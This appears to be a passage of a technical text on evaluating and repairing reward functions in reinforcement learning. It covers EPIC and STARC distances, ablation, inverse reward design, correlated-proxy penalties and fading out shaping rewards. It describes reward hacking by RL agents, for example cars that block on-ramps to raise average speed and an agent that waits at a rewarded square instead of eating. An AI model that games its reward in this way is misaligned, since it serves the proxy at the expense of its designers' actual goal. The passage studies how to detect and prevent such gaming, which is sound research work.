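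A neural network has no terms to read, but on a small grid a designer can still calculate its output for every square and see whether the center stands out. This doesn't work for a reward with memory, like the one Zheng and colleagues found, because its output for a square depends on everything the agent has done before. Checking every possible input is also impractical for a humanoid with 376 measurements.

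### Removing one term at a time

A designer can test whether a term matters by deleting it, training new agents on the remaining reward, and comparing their fitness with that of agents trained on the full reward. The agents must be new because changing the reward doesn't affect the behavior of an agent that has finished learning. If deleting the center bonus makes short-lived agents eat less but doesn't affect long-lived ones, the bonus was speeding up learning.

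Comparing the candidates from a search is a poor substitute for changing one thing at a time. Among all 240 of Metoyer's candidates, those with a positive weight for drops scored 0.296 on average and those with a negative weight scored 0.201. Among the 120 random candidates alone, those with a positive weight scored lower (0.105 against 0.171). Metoyer suggests that CMA-ES concentrated on variations of its early winners, so any feature those winners shared would look useful. Changing one thing at a time could also show whether the hand-designed reward did so well on KeyCorridor because Metoyer had adapted it to that task or because its door need refilled.

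Removal tests need many training runs. On UnlockPickup, the success rates of 20 agents trained on the same reward had a standard deviation of 0.19. With 20 runs for each version of the reward, a difference of less than about 0.12 could easily be chance. With three runs for each, as in the search, that threshold rises to about 0.3.

A removal test can also miss a term's effect when another term has the same effect. On the H-shaped map, a reward might include a bonus for each end of the crossbar. Deleting either bonus might change little, because the other still leads the agent to the crossbar, but deleting both would slow learning. Even a clear result shows only that a term helps under the test's conditions.

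### Measuring the distance from a reference

A designer can also measure how far a reward is from the objective. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. It first adjusts each reward function R:

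C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + 𝔼[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the state the agent leaves, a its action and s′ the state it enters, while S, A and S′ are drawn at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average for leaving s′, and removes any constant. If R includes a potential-based term, these averages cancel it exactly. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps:

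distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

For the star map, assume 14 equally common situations: standing on one of the 13 squares, or eating a meal. A potential-based bonus of any size for the center has an EPIC distance of 0 from the meals-only reward. A plain bonus of 0.05 has a distance of 0.025, and one of 0.1 has a distance of 0.05. EPIC therefore distinguishes rewarding the agent for approaching the center from rewarding it for staying there. But it places both plain bonuses close to the objective, even though one of them stops a perfect learner from eating.

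Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent's loss from maximizing the wrong reward has an upper limit proportional to the distance. In this example, with γ = 0.99, the limit for the smaller bonus is at least 10 discounted meals. The best policy earns only about 7, so even a policy that earned none would fall within the limit.

The experiments were more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards for a maze in which the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true one using steps taken by a random agent. They then trained new agents, both in the original maze and in one where they had moved the wall. Returns closer to zero are better:

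| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

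For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted good results even after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. A random agent rarely goes there, so a sample of its steps gave a tiny distance. When the sample mixed random steps with an expert's, the distance rose to 0.40. A waiting agent could go undetected in the same way if the sample contained no waiting.

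EPIC ignores how the environment works. It gives the 0.1 bonus the same distance whether or not waiting is possible, although the bonus is harmful only if the agent can wait. The random states in the formula also produce steps that no agent could take, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate for these steps.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, address this with a family of distances that use the environment's own rules. One version replaces the random averages with V, the value of each state under a fixed policy such as acting at random:

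C(s, a) = 𝔼[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is now the state that actually follows. The method divides each adjusted reward by its overall size, then measures the difference between the two. This distance is zero only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it sets upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. It was harder to estimate for a simulated robot arm, where two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart on a scale from 0 to 2, although the method still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

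Both distances need a reference reward, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups that agree. But searches in the same environments could agree for the wrong reason, because they would all lack the same information. If fitness is a count of meals, the meals-only reward can be the reference. REvolve's evaluators only compared videos, so they supplied no step-by-step reward to measure against.

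A large distance from the objective may also be desirable. The Fish-or-Bait reward that penalized fish was the best one for some lifetimes, but a designer who rejected every reward far from the objective would have rejected it.

### Comparing rankings instead

A designer without a reference reward may still be able to rank whole histories, or trajectories. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how similarly two reward functions rank a set of trajectories, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports values between 0.60 and 0.72 for its learned rewards on three simulated movement tasks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for this measure over training agents, because training takes a lot of computation and shows only the behavior that a reward ranks highest. Both papers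 compare against a known reward, but a designer could instead compare a searched reward with the search's fitness scores, which already cover thousands of histories.

Suppose its records include an agent making round trips of 14 steps, one making slower trips of 28 steps, and one waiting at the center. A reward with the safe center bonus of 0.05 ranks two of the three pairs of agents in the same order as the meal count, while a reward with the harmful bonus of 0.1 ranks only one pair in that order. Subtracting disagreements from agreements and dividing by three gives 0.33 for the safe bonus and −0.33 for the harmful one. If no recorded agent waited, both would score a perfect 1.

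### Retraining in altered environments

A designer can create the missing situations by changing the environment and training again. On the star map, four changes would test the center bonus in different ways:

| Change | Bonus of 0.05 | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the center to other coordinates | Still rewards the old square | Still rewards the old square |
| Open a passage that saves one step each way between food and water | A perfect learner uses it | A perfect learner ignores it, even if it cannot wait |
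| Let agents live for 100,000 steps instead of 20,000 | They keep eating | They stop after about 40,000 |
| Raise the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 | They keep eating | They stop after about 6,000 |

The last two rows apply to an agent that learned the round trip before the designer added the waiting action. The fault in the passage is milder. With a bonus of 0.1, an agent that must keep moving earns more by crossing the center than by taking the shorter route, so it eats about 14% fewer meals than it could.

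On a small map, a designer can calculate the best policy exactly instead of training a stronger learner, as Booth and colleagues did for the experts' rewards. This would expose the harmful bonus immediately. In a large environment, the designer can only train for longer or with a better algorithm, and an even better learner might still find a new flaw in the reward.

The tests should train new agents on the finished reward. In the maze experiment, the method that learned rewards from demonstrations also trained agents while it was learning the rewards. Those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. An agent that learned while its reward was changing may therefore behave well even though the final reward is poor.

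A bad result can also mean that the altered environment is harder to learn in. Training a second group on the objective alone, in the same altered environment, helps separate the two explanations. This adds training runs, but retraining can still take far fewer than searching. Metoyer's final comparisons took 340 training runs, while the search took 1,560.

In one version of moving the corridor, which requires no training, the designer replays a recorded path, moves the walls around it, and checks whether the reward along the path changes. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, use the same idea to teach a robot arm to keep away from a laptop next to a harmless cup. When they corrected only the arm's movements, no model learned that the laptop was the reason, and all of them also avoided the area around the cup. When they kept the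 movement fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model learned nearly the right rule, though others avoided too wide an area. On the star map, if the reward stays the same after the center moves, it must depend on coordinates rather than on the crossing.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer won't think of every alteration, so some methods try to limit the harm from a faulty reward. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for cases like the forgotten lava, treats the written reward as evidence about the objective. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behavior in the training environment:

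P(r̃ | r\*, M) ∝ exp(β · 𝔼[r\*(ξ)])

Here r̃ is the proxy, r\* the true objective, M the training environment, ξ the robot's path when it plans with r̃ in M, and β a measure of how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible objective, given the proxy. If the training map has no lava, objectives that penalize lava fit the evidence as well as objectives that ignore it. The robot samples plausible objectives and plans for the least favorable ones, so it goes around the lava.

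This method worked reliably in simple maps where the robot could recognize lava as a separate terrain. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square, but much less when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. One drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a set of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one.

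Part of this reasoning also applies to a reward that no person wrote. A search, like a careful designer, keeps a reward because it worked in certain environments, so the reward's values are a poor guide in situations that never came up there. An agent that reasoned this way would probably have avoided pressing Metoyer's reset, since nothing in the search showed whether doing so was good.

Inverse reward design's model of the robot does not fit searched rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expected a nearly perfect planner, but a searched reward compensates for a particular agent's limits. Applying their method to the Fish-or-Bait reward that penalizes fish would wrongly suggest that the designer prefers worms. Avoiding this error would require simulating how the actual agent learns under each possible reward, which is close to repeating the search. It makes more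 sense to apply the method to the fitness function, which the designer wrote. That leaves open what the designer would want in situations the fitness function does not cover.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer further questions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar method, which trains an agent on the proxy, asks people to compare its behavior with that of a reference policy, and corrects the reward only for steps that wrongly received a high value. For the harmful center bonus, people would see one agent waiting and another eating, and the correction would lower the reward for waiting.

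### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can limit how far the agent departs from behavior that is already acceptable, instead of correcting the reward. *Correlated Proxies* starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the steps the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

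By this definition, the bonus of 0.1 is a hackable proxy if the base policy makes ordinary round trips, because its correlation with the meals-only reward is 0.99 but the policy that maximizes it never eats. The bonus of 0.05 is not hackable.

To prevent hacking, the method subtracts a penalty from the expected proxy reward:

J(π, r̃) − σ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

J(π, r̃) is the average proxy reward per step under policy π, r is the correlation, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The term χ² measures how much the agent's share of time in each situation differs from the base policy's. For example, an agent that makes round trips under the base policy spends 2 of every 14 steps at the center. If it instead waits there forever, χ² is 14/2 − 1 = 6, and with a bonus of 0.1 the penalty is about 0.085 per step. Waiting then scores 0.015 instead of 0.1, while a round trip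 still scores 0.086, so the agent keeps eating.

*Correlated Proxies* tested the method in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking highway on-ramps. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). "Similar actions" is the usual method for language models. It penalizes unusual choices instead of unusual situations.

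| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Similar actions | Similar situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

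The proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every environment, and keeping to similar situations always did better. The insulin simulation shows why keeping actions similar is not enough, since slightly smaller doses at each step can add up to dangerous glucose levels. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each environment, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way.

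Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this method still relies too much on one proxy. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their agents had better worst-case results in five environments, as expected from this training, and also did better on average over a wide range of correlations. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a second version of their method shows which features the worst case depends on, so a designer can see where the proxy is most vulnerable.

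These methods need a base policy worth staying close to, and a designer who searches for a reward may not have one. The search was meant to improve on the obvious candidate, an agent trained on the objective alone. In the worm-hunting world that agent ate almost nothing, so staying close to it would lose most of the benefit of the searched reward. The penalty would also discourage an agent from using a newly opened passage on the star map, because the base policy never went there.

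### Fading the reward out

If a reward is useful only while the agent is learning, the designer can remove it gradually. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PIES that multiplies the extra reward by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0 before training ends. On the star map, fading out a center bonus of 0.1 within 20,000 steps would remove it before the slower learner discovered that waiting earned reward.

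The designer should count meals separately while the bonus fades, because the total reward falls as the bonus shrinks even if the agent eats just as much. If the agent eats less, it may still have needed the bonus, and if it eats more, the bonus was probably hindering it. Reward totals can also mislead when the reward stays the same. With the reset, Metoyer's agents collected slightly more of the searched reward per episode than without it (0.637 versus 0.592), but far fewer of them solved the task.

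Removing the reward does not undo its effect on earlier training. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that a bonus which fades to zero no longer distorts the agent's return, but points out that the earlier training is not erased. An agent that has stopped exploring may never learn that its habits are no longer rewarded. The speed of the change may also matter. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) compares sudden and gradual switches between two rewards for robots, on the expectation that a sudden switch can disrupt the agent's value estimates and a very slow one wastes computation.

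Fading can also remove help that the agent still needs. Forbes and colleagues tested PIES and two potential-based methods in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely score without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. None of the three did better than leaving the bonus in permanently. Their own method, ADOPS, did. It keeps the bonus for as long as it is useful and changes it only where the bonus would alter which action is best for the game's own score.

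ADOPS relies on the agent's own estimates of which action is best, so it would not suit an agent whose estimates are permanently wrong, like the worm-hunting planner. ADOPS would treat returning to the empty spot as the best action and cancel the reward that sends the planner elsewhere. Fading the reward out would also fail, because this planner always needs it.
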